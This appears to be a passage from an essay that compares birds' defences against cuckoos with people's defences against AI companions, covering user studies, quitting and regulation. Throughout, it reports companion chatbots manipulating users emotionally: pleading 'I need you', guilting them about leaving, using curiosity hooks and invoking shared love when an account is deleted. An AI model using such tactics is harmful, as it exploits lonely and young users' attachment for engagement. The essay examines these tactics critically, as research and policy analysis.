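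## How fast defences appear

A defence does little for a population until enough individuals use it. Birds can change their behaviour or learn from their neighbours within days, but a defence that depends on new genes takes many generations to spread.

### Changes in individual behaviour

Phenotypic plasticity is an individual's ability to adjust its behaviour to circumstances without genetic change. Some of the best evidence of it in a cuckoo host comes from Wicken Fen in Cambridgeshire, where Davies and his colleagues have studied reed warblers since 1985. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* (Thorogood and Davies, 2013) reports that cuckoos parasitised 24% of the warblers' nests in 1985 but only 1% in 2012. The number of warblers hardly changed over that period, but the number of female cuckoos fell sharply. Nobody knows why the cuckoos declined, but the most likely causes are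 a shortage of caterpillars for the adults to eat and worsening conditions on migration or in Africa.

The warblers' defences declined too. In the 1980s, 96% of pairs mobbed a stuffed cuckoo at the nest, but by 2012 fewer than half mobbed a model. The researchers also put a model cuckoo egg in each of several hundred nests during laying. Some eggs looked clearly different from the warblers' own, and others matched them closely. At some nests, they showed the warblers a model or stuffed cuckoo before adding a matching egg.

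| Years | Odd eggs rejected | Matching eggs rejected | Matching eggs rejected after seeing a cuckoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | 31 of 42 (74%) | 1 of 25 (4%) | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| 1997 | 32 of 126 (25%) | 6 of 39 (15%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| 2012 | 11 of 59 (19%) | 3 of 26 (12%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

According to the paper's abstract, rejection of odd eggs fell from 61% to 11%. Those figures do not match the counts and may come from a fitted curve.

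Most of the fall in egg rejection came by 1997, when cuckoos were parasitising between 2% and 6% of nests, according to Davies. The later drop from 25% to 19% could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore better evidence of one large drop in rejection within about 12 years than of a steady decline over three decades.

The warblers mobbed stuffed jays and sparrowhawks about as often as before, so they had not simply become less aggressive. However, the researchers tested only 11 to 24 pairs with each in any period.

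Genetic change is unlikely to explain such a rapid fall. By Davies's figures, a warbler that rejects suspect eggs loses an average of 9% of its own eggs when there is no cuckoo egg in the nest. If young warblers always inherited their parents' behaviour and cuckoos had disappeared completely in 1985, the ratio of rejecters to accepters would have shrunk by roughly 9% in each generation.

Among the nests tested with odd eggs, that ratio fell from 31:11 to 32:94, or about eightfold. At 9% a generation, a fall this large would take about 22 generations, or some 45 years if a generation lasts two years. Warblers probably make fewer mistakes with odd eggs than with matching ones, so the genetic change would be even slower. Birds arriving from elsewhere could have sped it up, but Thorogood and Davies consider flexible behaviour a much more likely explanation.

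Only a third to a half of adult warblers survive each year, so fewer than one in a thousand of the birds tested in the 1980s would still have been alive in 1997. Few individual birds can therefore have changed their behaviour over the whole period. Instead, the experience of each new generation probably changed. Warblers that grew up around few cuckoos had less reason to develop the defence, even if they had the same genes as earlier birds.

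Reed warblers elsewhere in Europe also reject more odd eggs where cuckoos are more common, and rejection rises about as steeply as at Wicken Fen. This suggests that the species shares a flexible response to risk. The evidence that individuals adjust to risk within a season is weaker. When Thorogood and Davies pooled all the years, warblers that laid when parasitism was high were more likely to reject odd eggs. Within 1985 and 1986 alone, the trend went the same way but could have been due to chance.

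Experiments can directly show an individual's response changing. Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023), in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, tested American robins, which reject nearly all cowbird eggs but only about half of deep blue ones. Each robin first received a model egg that resembled either a cowbird's or its own. A day later, the researchers removed the egg if it was still there and added a deep blue one. Robins rejected the blue egg in 18 of 23 nests after a cowbird-like egg, but in only 9 of 20 after a robin-like egg. A single encounter with a cowbird-like egg thus seems to have made robins more likely to reject a different odd egg the next day.

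In a mathematical model by Xu and colleagues, learning of this kind sped up the evolution of better inborn discrimination. As learning became more important, hosts evolved to reject eggs that differed less from their own, and parasites evolved closer mimicry. Learning might have been expected to slow this evolution, since birds that can learn have less need of inborn discrimination.

### Learning from neighbours

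A warbler that has never met a cuckoo can learn about cuckoos from its neighbours. In *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism*, Davies and Welbergen (2009) let reed warblers watch neighbours mob either a cuckoo or a harmless parrot. Warblers that had watched neighbours mob a cuckoo then mobbed cuckoos more at their own nests, but did not mob parrots more. Watching neighbours mob a parrot did not change how warblers responded to either bird.

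So the warblers had learned about cuckoos, not just become more excitable. They also did not learn to attack whatever their neighbours attacked, which suggests that they learn about some birds more readily than others. Across this experiment and a later one, about 30% more pairs mobbed cuckoos after watching their neighbours do so. That is a large change for a single season, though smaller than the fall in mobbing at Wicken Fen.

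The later experiment showed how the female cuckoo's two colour forms, grey and a rarer reddish-brown, weaken this defence. As the University of Cambridge reported in 2012, Rose Thorogood and Davies placed models of the two forms at neighbouring nests and then tested the warblers that had watched the mobbing. These warblers mobbed more, but only when they saw the form their neighbours had mobbed. As one form becomes common, the local warblers learn to recognise it, so females of the other form have a better chance of laying unnoticed.

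Learning to recognise cuckoos of one colour did not protect the warblers against cuckoos of another. Warnings about companion AI could be too narrow in the same way. A user who has learned to distrust "Please don't leave, I need you!" may not recognise "before you go, I want to say one more thing" as another attempt to keep them in the conversation.

Neighbours' alarm calls can also affect whether warblers reject eggs. Cuckoos parasitised about 5% of nests at Wicken Fen in 2013 and 2014. For *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences* (2016), Thorogood and Davies gave 82 pairs of warblers different evidence that a cuckoo was nearby. They placed a model cuckoo or parrot at each pair's own nest and another on a neighbour's territory, where a loudspeaker played warblers' mobbing calls to attract the pair. They then drew forty brown spots on one of the pair's eggs to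 make it look foreign, and returned three days later.

Only 14 pairs rejected an egg. Rejection was clearly higher among pairs that had encountered a cuckoo both at their own nest and at a neighbour's, but a cuckoo at only one of the two made no measurable difference. In a second experiment with 32 pairs, one encounter at each nest led to more rejection than two at the pair's own nest. Rejection therefore depended on the combination of evidence, not just on the number of cuckoos the warblers had seen.

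Seeing what looks like a cuckoo at the nest is not reliable evidence alone, and neither is learning from neighbours that one is nearby. The bird at the nest may be a hawk or a cuckoo that does not lay, and a cuckoo next door may never find the nest. This could also explain why the sight of a cuckoo stopped increasing egg rejection at Wicken Fen as cuckoos became rare. In the 1980s, most warblers would already have known from their neighbours that cuckoos were about.

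The warblers were not simply copying their neighbours. Among 18 pairs that encountered a cuckoo next door and then one at their own nest, 2 of the 10 that mobbed it rejected an egg, compared with 3 of the 8 that did not. This small sample shows no sign that birds that adopt one defence also adopt the other.

A warbler can learn from its neighbours that cuckoos are active, but it probably has to learn for itself what its own eggs look like. *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* points out that a host cannot reliably watch other birds recognise and remove foreign eggs inside their nests.

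### Whether new defences have spread through genes

Three bird populations are well known for apparently gaining egg rejection within a few decades. If natural selection had produced a new genetic defence in that time, evolution could protect hosts much faster than the reed warbler calculation suggests.

In Japan, common cuckoos began to parasitise the azure-winged magpie only a few decades ago. *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2014) cites studies in which the magpies' rejection of foreign eggs rose from zero to between 30% and 60% in 20 years. The magpies also mobbed cuckoos more often. *Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection* (Jiang, Liang and Zhang, 2025) reviews the proposal that egg rejection rose too fast for the change to be genetic. On this view, the magpies' ancestors had evolved the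 ability to reject eggs long before, and contact with cuckoos led the birds to use it again.

Magpies on the Asian mainland can reject foreign eggs even where they have had no recent need to. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025) put red or blue model eggs into nests at three sites (*Geographical Variation in Egg Rejection by Azure‐Winged Magpies (Cyanopica cyanus) Across China*). The magpies rejected nearly all of them, although the researchers had found no parasitised nests at two of the sites. Jiang and colleagues found that magpies at one of these two sites, Fusong, rejected quail eggs from 28 of 31 nests. Unparasitised magpies in South Korea also reject foreign eggs.

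These findings make it plausible that the ability to reject eggs is old, but they do not show that contact with cuckoos triggered it in Japan. The Chinese magpies seem to reject odd eggs whether or not cuckoos are present. At Fusong, they rejected them in 13 of 16 nests before the cuckoos arrived for the summer and in all 15 nests tested afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. If Japanese magpies had inherited the same behaviour, they should have rejected cuckoo eggs from the start. They may have needed a cue that the Chinese birds do not, or genes for rejection may have become rare in Japan and then spread again.

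The Chinese sites may also be less free of cuckoos than they seem. Zhou and colleagues often heard Indian cuckoos near Fusong and know of parasitised magpies 320 kilometres away. The magpies at the other unparasitised site spread there from lower latitudes only in recent decades, so their ancestors may have met cuckoos not long ago.

For magpies in Spain, even the size of the change is unclear. Davies says that their rejection of eggs unlike their own rose by 28% in nine years, as the share of nests parasitised by great spotted cuckoos grew from 40% to 60%. Yang and colleagues say that rejection of great spotted cuckoo eggs, which look much like the magpies' own, rose from nothing to 10% in ten years, so the two figures may measure different things. Davies thinks the change could reflect flexible behaviour, as at Wicken Fen, and neither figure can show whether it was genetic.

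People took the village weaver, an African bird, to the Caribbean island of Hispaniola more than 200 years ago, and it had no brood parasites there until the shiny cowbird arrived in the 1970s. In *The decline of an adaptation* (1989), Cruz and Wiley reported that the island's weavers accepted both model eggs and other weavers' eggs that looked unlike their own. They suggested that the weavers' defence of rejecting foreign eggs had declined without cuckoos. In *Rapid increase of host defence against brood parasites* (1999), Robert and Sorci found frequent rejection and concluded that the defence had returned within about 16 years, after the cowbirds arrived.

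The weavers may never have lost the ability. *Persistence of egg recognition in the absence of cuckoo brood parasitism* (Lahti, 2006) points out that the earlier studies used different methods, which could have produced an apparent rise in rejection. Cruz later became more doubtful about the loss. *Egg rejection behavior in a population exposed to parasitism* (Cruz, Prather and colleagues, 2008) reports that weavers tested across a wide area of Hispaniola rejected 85% of cowbird eggs but only 23% of eggs that matched their own. They rejected cowbird eggs more often where the researchers had seen cowbirds, so the behaviour may be flexible.

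None of the three cases shows that a new genetic defence spread within a few decades. The Hispaniola case is the most likely of the three to reflect an ability the hosts already had. It is also encouraging for hosts that face a new parasite, because the weavers' ability probably evolved against an African cuckoo but works well against an American cowbird's eggs.

### Defences that outlast the parasite

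Lahti compared the weavers on Hispaniola with weavers in The Gambia, where their ancestors probably came from. He also compared weavers in South Africa with those on Mauritius, where people introduced them in 1886. In each nest, he replaced one egg with a foreign egg, usually from another weaver, and measured how much the foreign egg differed from the most similar egg left in the clutch.

The island weavers rejected foreign eggs less often, but mainly because their own eggs had changed. In Africa, a female's eggs look alike but differ from other females' eggs, so a foreign egg is easy to spot. On the islands, eggs had come to vary more within a clutch and less between females. When Lahti allowed for these changes, he found no significant decline in the birds' ability to recognise a foreign egg after about 60 generations on Mauritius and more than 100 on Hispaniola.

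The red-billed leiothrix, an Asian songbird, shows a similar pattern. People first released it in Hawaii, which has no cuckoos, in 1911. About a century later, Yang and colleagues put a pure white model egg into nests there and in China. The birds deserted one nest in each place and rejected the egg in all the others, 17 in Hawaii and 19 in China. A white egg is easy to recognise, so the test could have missed a small decline in the birds' ability to tell foreign eggs from their own. As with the weavers, the eggs within a clutch had become less alike in Hawaii.

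The leiothrix and the weavers kept their defence for a century or more, while the reed warblers at Wicken Fen largely stopped using theirs within about 12 years. These findings are compatible, because the warblers may have kept the ability to defend themselves but stopped using it when the risk became too low to justify using it. The leiothrix and the weavers may lose so little by keeping their defence that selection has hardly acted against it.

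The changes in the weavers' eggs were probably genetic, so they give some idea of how fast evolution can alter a defence. They took no more than about 60 to 100 generations, or roughly one to two centuries at Lahti's estimate of 1.9 years per generation. For people, 60 generations would be about 1,600 years.

### How long genetic change would take in people

Geneticists use a simple formula, the breeder's equation, to predict how fast selection changes a trait:

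R = h² × S

R is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation between individuals that comes from genetic differences they can pass on. S, the selection differential, is the difference between the average parent and the average person, with parents weighted by their number of children.

Suppose the trait is resistance to an AI companion's pleas, measured in standard deviations. With illustrative values of 0.4 for heritability (h²) and 0.1 standard deviations for the selection differential (S), the average would rise by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 standard deviations per generation. A shift of one standard deviation would then take 1 / 0.04 = 25 generations, or 675 years at 27 years per generation.

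If 16% of people can now ignore an AI companion's pleas, and resistance follows a bell curve, raising average resistance by one standard deviation would increase that share to about half.

The assumed selection is also strong. An S of 0.1 means that people have about 10% more children than average for each standard deviation of extra resistance. If the average were two children, someone one standard deviation more resistant than average would have about 2.2. The table shows how the result changes with other values.

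| Heritability (h²) | Selection (S) | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 25 | 675 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 12.5 | about 340 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 225 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 250 | 6,750 |

No measurement of companion AI's effect on family size supports any of these values of S. The true value could be zero, in which case there would be no genetic response. It could also be negative, if people who respond strongly to pleas for care tend to have more children, and selection would then make the population more susceptible. Nobody has measured the heritability of resistance to companion AI either. The calculation also assumes that both values, and the products themselves, stay the same for centuries.

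Even with the fastest values in the table, genetic change would be far too slow. Replika launched nine years ago, a third of a human generation, and ELIZA appeared 60 years ago, just over two generations. If selection had acted at the illustrative rate since ELIZA, average resistance would have risen by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

Only learning and culture can produce new human defences nearly as fast as companies update their products. Like the weavers faced with cowbird eggs, people may also have old abilities that help, such as a wariness of others who use guilt to get their way. Whether they apply this wariness to a program depends on their experience and on what others tell them, and both can change within a single product's lifetime.

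## How well users protect themselves

Birds can defend themselves against a cuckoo when the adult arrives, when its egg is in the nest, and after its chick hatches. People's defences against companion AI follow a similar order. They can decline to start using a companion, recognise that it is a machine, refuse to care for it even when it appeals for care, or limit the time they spend with it.

### Not starting

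Most people never start using AI companions, and only 4% of American adults in Pew's survey used chatbots for companionship. The average person probably loses little by abstaining, since several weeks with an AI companion relieved loneliness no better than journaling or word games. Someone who has nobody else to talk to may lose more.

This defence is weaker than it looks because many people start using AI for reasons other than companionship. Kirk and colleagues found that a third of the adults in their month-long experiment had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general assistants.

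For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it most intensively at first used it more for companionship later, even after the researchers allowed for how many had wanted companionship at the start. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) also suggests that regular use alone may deepen the bond, even if users confide little. Someone who opens an app to write a fantasy story may therefore begin a relationship without consciously deciding to.

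### Recognising the machine

Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, so she knew it was a program. He later recalled that after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University studied such behaviour in experiments they called "computers are social actors". In one, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They were kinder when they gave the ratings on that computer than on a different one, much as people soften criticism to someone's face. Yet they denied that they would be polite to a computer. Nass proposed that cues such as language trigger social habits, which people follow without thinking about what they are dealing with.

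Those computers were crude, but knowing that a partner is a machine doesn't prevent closeness to modern AI either. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), German students answered personal questions and read a partner's answers to the same ones. The partner's answers came from either a person or a language model, and the researchers told participants which, sometimes falsely.

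Participants who believed their partner was human ended with an average closeness of 4.2 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.7 for those who believed it was AI. Closeness rose during the conversation by about 1.2 points in the first group and 1.0 point in the second, so more than half of the final gap seems to have existed before the personal questions began. These were 15-minute sessions with unfamiliar partners, so they show how closeness begins but not how labeling a partner as AI affects a long attachment.

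Using a companion can also change what people believe about AI. In Kirk's experiment, four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI raised participants' ratings of how conscious AI seems by 11 points out of 100, compared with four weeks with a relationship-avoiding one. Their belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings was about 5 points higher, although most still thought it was not. A single conversation did not measurably change that belief. A user can therefore still know that a companion is a program but become less sure that a program cannot suffer.

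### What a reliable label changes

Without a label, a person may not know whether a message saying "I'm lonely, please stay" comes from a friend, a fraudster or a program. The formula for the critical parasitism frequency, p* = C / (B + C), can show when refusing all such appeals prevents more harm than it causes. Here p* is the share of appeals that must be false, B is the harm someone avoids by refusing a false appeal, and C is the harm done by refusing a real one, including the harm to whoever needed help.

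Suppose that refusing a real appeal does five times as much harm as refusing a false one prevents. Then p* = 5 / (1 + 5), or about 83%, so general distrust does more good than harm only if more than 83% of appeals are false. If 70 out of 100 appeals are false, refusing all 100 prevents 70 units of harm but causes 30 × 5 = 150. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured B or C for people.

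| Cost of refusing a real appeal, relative to the saving from refusing a false one | Distrust pays if more than this share is false |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| Twice as much | 67% |
| Five times | 83% |
| Twenty times | 95% |

The reed warblers' threshold was only 17%, because a needless rejection harmed them far less than a cuckoo did. For people, however, ignoring a friend in real distress could be much worse than giving a program another ten minutes. General suspicion is therefore likely to be a poor defence for anyone who still hears from people in need.

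A reliable label lets people refuse false appeals without turning away a friend. Even an imperfect label helps. If it marks 63 of the 70 false appeals in the example, only 7 of the 37 unlabelled appeals are false, or 19%. That is far below the 83% threshold, so a person does best to trust every unlabelled appeal and refuse every labelled one.

People who use a companion app already know which appeals come from a program, but their difficulty is in bringing themselves to refuse. Some reed warblers in Wales were in a similar position when they pecked hard at a model egg and then kept it.

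Guilt and lost comfort reduce B in the formula. If ignoring a companion makes someone feel worse than staying would, B is negative and they are better off staying, even if they are certain the appeal is false. Some users may also enjoy comforting a character, which would be another reason to answer.

### Labels and reminders

If users already know that they are talking to a machine, telling them so should change little. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this with 1,500 British adults. They gave everyone the same chatbot, which argued for a government policy, but varied the notices.

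| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The same label plus the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The instructions revealed which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would persuade people and that it was supposed to hide this aim. The plain label did not meaningfully change how much the chatbot persuaded people, how warmly they felt towards it or how manipulative they found it. At least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

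People who read the instructions argued back more and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative. But after the two compulsory rounds, they sent slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice. Knowing a chatbot's purpose may therefore help users resist what it tells them without leading them to end the conversation sooner.

A similar notice on a companion app might tell users that the system chooses replies to keep them talking. The experiment covered one short political conversation, so it does not show that such a notice would weaken an attachment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect may fade as people get used to the notice, and that a company could describe its purpose misleadingly.

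In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults spent a month talking to Day, a companion whose instructions included a hidden goal for each conversation. Some felt pushed when Day kept asking about their feelings, and felt that it was deliberately taking over when it said it was bored and changed the subject. Users could resist by giving minimal or absurd answers, or by leaving.

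Yun and her co-authors then revealed Day's goals and the profiles it had built of its users. Some participants felt empowered. Others were disenchanted, as if they had seen a puppet's strings, and lost some of what they had enjoyed about the companion. Because the reveal came after the month of conversations, the study cannot show whether knowing this earlier would have changed how they used Day.

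Reminders may also do harm. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, made this case in an opinion paper in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their argument:

- People in relationships with chatbots already know that their companions are not human, and still become strongly attached.
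- Many confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge them or gossip. Confiding increases closeness, so a reminder could deepen the attachment.
- Someone who feels isolated may feel lonelier when reminded that their only source of support is not a person.
- In the most extreme cases, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wishes to join the companion in its own reality.

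There is good evidence for the first point, and some that the knowledge can hurt. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) wrote, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", and explained that there seemed to be no one else. A reminder might bring such sadness to mind, but this comment is not evidence that a reminder caused it.

The claim that reminders deepen attachment is weaker. In Kleinert's experiment, students who believed their partner was an AI wrote shorter replies and felt less close. But these students had not sought out a companion, and people who have may react differently.

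A reminder can tell users nothing new and still hurt them if it makes them think about a painful fact at a bad moment. The timing would then matter more than the information, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suggest that reminders may be less harmful during less emotional conversations. According to Michigan State University (2026), they want researchers to study the wording of reminders and their effect on emotional dependence.

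### Refusing care

Refusing a single appeal from an unfamiliar chatbot seems fairly easy. In the farewell experiments, even the most effective message kept people for less than two minutes on average. Leaving a companion after months of conversation can be much harder.

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analyses 318 posts about Character.AI by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. The researchers searched for words such as "addict" and "quit", so the posts illustrate overreliance but cannot show how common it is. The paper paraphrases the posts to protect the teenagers' privacy.

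One teenager had deleted the app but still thought about the characters every day: "I feel like I abandoned them." Another felt bad while talking to a bot because it was fake, but knowing this did not stop the anxiety they felt when away from it.

An app can also make leaving harder at the last step. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the message that Character.AI showed in 2025 to users about to delete their accounts. The message warned that they would lose their characters and chats, and also "the love that we shared". Users need to know that deletion erases their chats, but the mention of love is an emotional appeal.

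### Limiting time and quitting

Users who set a time limit don't have to judge each appeal, just as reed warblers that limit how long they care for a chick don't have to recognise it as a cuckoo. But the teenagers' posts show why people find such limits hard to keep.

| What the post described | Posts out of 318 |
|---|---|
| Frustration at being unable to stop | 60 |
| Realising that the app was affecting their life badly | 40 |
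| Asking for advice on quitting | 36 |
| Using it less after new relationships or other priorities | 18 |
| Losing interest because of stricter content filters | 17 |
| Quitting and then returning | 15 |

Several teenagers who relapsed had repeatedly deleted and reinstalled the app, one of them "whenever I'm feeling low". People tend to set a limit when they feel able to manage without the companion, but they have to keep it when they are upset and want comfort. Having deleted the app does little to help then, because they can reinstall it within minutes.

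Some teenagers stopped using the app almost without trying once they made friends, started a job or began a relationship. Meeting the same need in another way may work better than resisting the app. The posts are not enough to establish this, because teenagers who had already cut down would also have had more time for other people.

The best way to quit may depend on what someone uses the chatbot for. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive use and identified three patterns: escaping into role-play, relying on a chatbot as a companion, and endlessly pursuing questions. The three groups found different strategies helpful, and replacing the chatbot with another activity seemed to suit role-players best. Researchers still dispute whether any of these patterns amounts to addiction.

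In the follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, 108 of the 439 people, or about a quarter, no longer used Character.AI after a year. Those who had used it more intensively at the start were less likely to have stopped. The odds of continuing were about three to one overall, and an estimated six to one for someone whose initial use was one standard deviation more intensive. Intensive users were also less likely to answer the second survey, so the share who quit may have been lower in the original group.

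The study closest to a trial of time limits on companion apps tested a complete break from general assistants. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, most of them mainly for productivity. Half gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the others for one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants, and participants received $40 a week.

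Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 46th percentile of loneliness. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Some asked friends or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI.

The break seems to have done participants little harm. Their working hours, mood and general well-being did not change measurably. When asked about their social lives, 42% described an improvement, about as many reported little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed results.

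Two weeks after the break, people in the longer group were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the others. They also said they used AI less, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. Only 442 of the 625 took part in this follow-up, so the lasting effect is less certain.

The trial is good evidence that a break can help, but it doesn't show that people can manage one alone, because participants were paid and had blocking software. Giving up a work tool is also different from giving up a confidant. A break might bring companion users back into contact with other people, or it might leave those who have no one else more isolated.

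### Whether experience protects people

Great reed warblers get better at recognising foreign eggs with experience. In Kirk's experiment, experience with the AI had varied effects on people. Some came to want it more, but 18% came to like and want it less, and 14% came to like it more without wanting it more. So about a third of participants showed no growing attachment, as measured by how sad they felt when conversations ended.

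On average, though, the sadness grew while participants' sense that the AI understood them declined. People who had talked to the AI for a month were also about twice as likely to choose to say goodbye as people in a separate study who had talked to it once. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

Long-term users show a similar pattern. Among the 331 people in Zhang's study who still used chatbots after a year, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. This group excludes people who lost interest, so the increase overstates how experience affects users in general. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the break reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, so long experience had not made a break unnecessary for them. Hours of daily use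 made no difference to the effect.

Experience seems to reduce people's enjoyment of relationship-seeking AI more reliably than it reduces their wish to return to it. A user who waits to get bored may eventually lose interest and leave, or may find it harder to stop even as the conversations become less satisfying.

### Who is least protected

Earlier studies that Shen and colleagues cite found more problematic use among people with low self-esteem and among those with high attachment anxiety, who worry that others will leave or reject them. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) may explain this, as it found that the way students used ChatGPT for emotional matters closely resembled the way they related to other people. Someone who finds it hard to ignore a partner's reproaches may therefore have the same difficulty with an AI companion's.

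De Freitas says adolescents may be especially vulnerable because their sensitivity to other people develops faster than their impulse control. He has a similar concern about bereaved older people. Researchers have not directly tested either idea, and studies of self-esteem and anxiety cannot show whether these traits lead to heavy use or result from it.

Each defence is probably hardest on isolated people. If they never start using the app, they may miss their only source of comfort, and a reminder or a time limit may leave them feeling more alone. Among the teenagers' posts, 39 described using Character.AI to cope with distress and 24 mentioned loneliness, while only 10 described it as a creative outlet and 8 as entertainment. Some teenagers had created characters to stand in for absent or unkind parents, and they cannot replace what the app gives them simply by seeing a friend.

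### Learning from other users

Reed warblers learn to mob cuckoos by watching their neighbours, but companion users often hide their use. Teenagers expressed shame in 18 of their posts, and some kept their use secret because they expected others to judge them. Only 10 posts mentioned worried family or friends. Previous research cited by Namvarpour and colleagues found that teenagers rarely discuss their chatbot use at home and that parents overestimate the safeguards.

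Stigma can protect people too. One teenager wanted to quit partly because the thought of telling future friends about the chats was embarrassing. But shame also makes it harder to ask friends and relatives for help, and their company might make the app less necessary.

Online forums let people ask for help without giving their names. In posts studied for *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), one user warned others, "Do not let yourself get hooked on AI." Shen and colleagues cite research showing that anonymous peer support has helped people with substance addictions, but whether it helps people leave an AI companion is unknown. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed posts by 291 teenagers, but 268 of them contributed only one post, so the researchers could not follow what happened to those teenagers after they asked for advice.

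The teenagers posted on a forum for Character.AI users that has more than 2.5 million members, many of whom enjoy the app and don't want to quit. In 27 posts, teenagers asked whether their own use was normal or a problem. Replies from other heavy users could reassure them when they had good reason to worry.

Forums also support people who are grieving for a companion. Members who treat the loss as a real bereavement offer sympathy that outsiders might not, which could help users recover. But this sympathy may also strengthen the belief that the companion was someone who needed its user, which could make the next companion's appeal harder to refuse.

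## What laws and product changes add

A reed warbler is protected only by the defences it has, but a law or a redesigned app can protect people who have never thought about the risk. These include the isolated users who find it hardest to refuse a companion or leave it.

Laws and product changes can restrict the signals a companion sends, help people recognise it as a machine, limit their exposure to it, or change what a company gains by keeping them as users. The table sorts three American laws and the European Union's AI Act by these four approaches.

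| Law | Signals | Recognition | Exposure | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Suicide and self-harm only | Notice at the start and every three hours | No rule | No rule |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Suicide and self-harm; sexual content for known minors | Notice if a reasonable person would be misled; regular notices for known minors | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | No rule |
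| California's Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027, for children | Claims of emotion, simulated romance, discouraging breaks and others | Regular notices | One hour a session and two hours a day by default | Limits on advertising and on selling data |
| EU AI Act | Manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm | Notice, unless it is obvious | No rule | No rule |

### Rules about what a companion may say

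California and New York laws barely restrict emotional manipulation of adults by companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to have a protocol that stops their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm and refers users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. But the bill does not prohibit a companion from telling an adult, "Please don't leave, I need you!" New York's law also requires a suicide protocol and does not address making users feel guilty for leaving.

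California has gone much further for children. Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, takes its name from Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a bill tracker's copy of the law, lists what companies must take "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from doing with a child. The list includes:

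- claiming to be conscious, capable of emotion or human
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- expressing romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- asking for gifts or purchases as though the relationship depended on them
- encouraging the child to hide their use.

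The law comes close to banning caregiving capture for under-18s, although it does not use the term. How well it covers the farewell tactics that De Freitas and his co-authors found depends on how courts interpret "discouraging breaks". The table gives a plausible interpretation.

| Reply to a child who says goodbye | Covered by Adam's Law? |
|---|---|
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | Yes, as discouraging a break and probably as claiming emotion |
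| The character grabs the user's arm | Yes, as discouraging a break |
| "You're leaving already?" | Probably |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | Probably |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | Unclear |
| The character carries on as before | Unclear |

A company that removed only the replies in the first four rows would keep the curiosity hook in the fifth row, which held people longest in the experiments.

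China's rules apply more widely. They came into force on 15 July 2026, and TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* reports that they forbid AI tools to "induce emotional dependence or addiction", to cater excessively to users or to damage their real relationships. They also restrict romantic relationships between AI and children and require safety evaluations for companion chatbots. A rule against inducing dependence can cover any tactic, including new ones, but it is harder to apply because a regulator would have to show that a companion caused the dependence, which researchers have struggled to do even in trials.

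The EU's AI Act has a similar problem. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban covers systems that have this effect as well as those built for it, which matters because nobody knows how many companions learned through training to plead with users to stay. But keeping someone in a chat for another minute is not significant harm. A regulator would have to show that many such minutes added up to lost sleep, money or friendships.

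### Rules about recognising the machine

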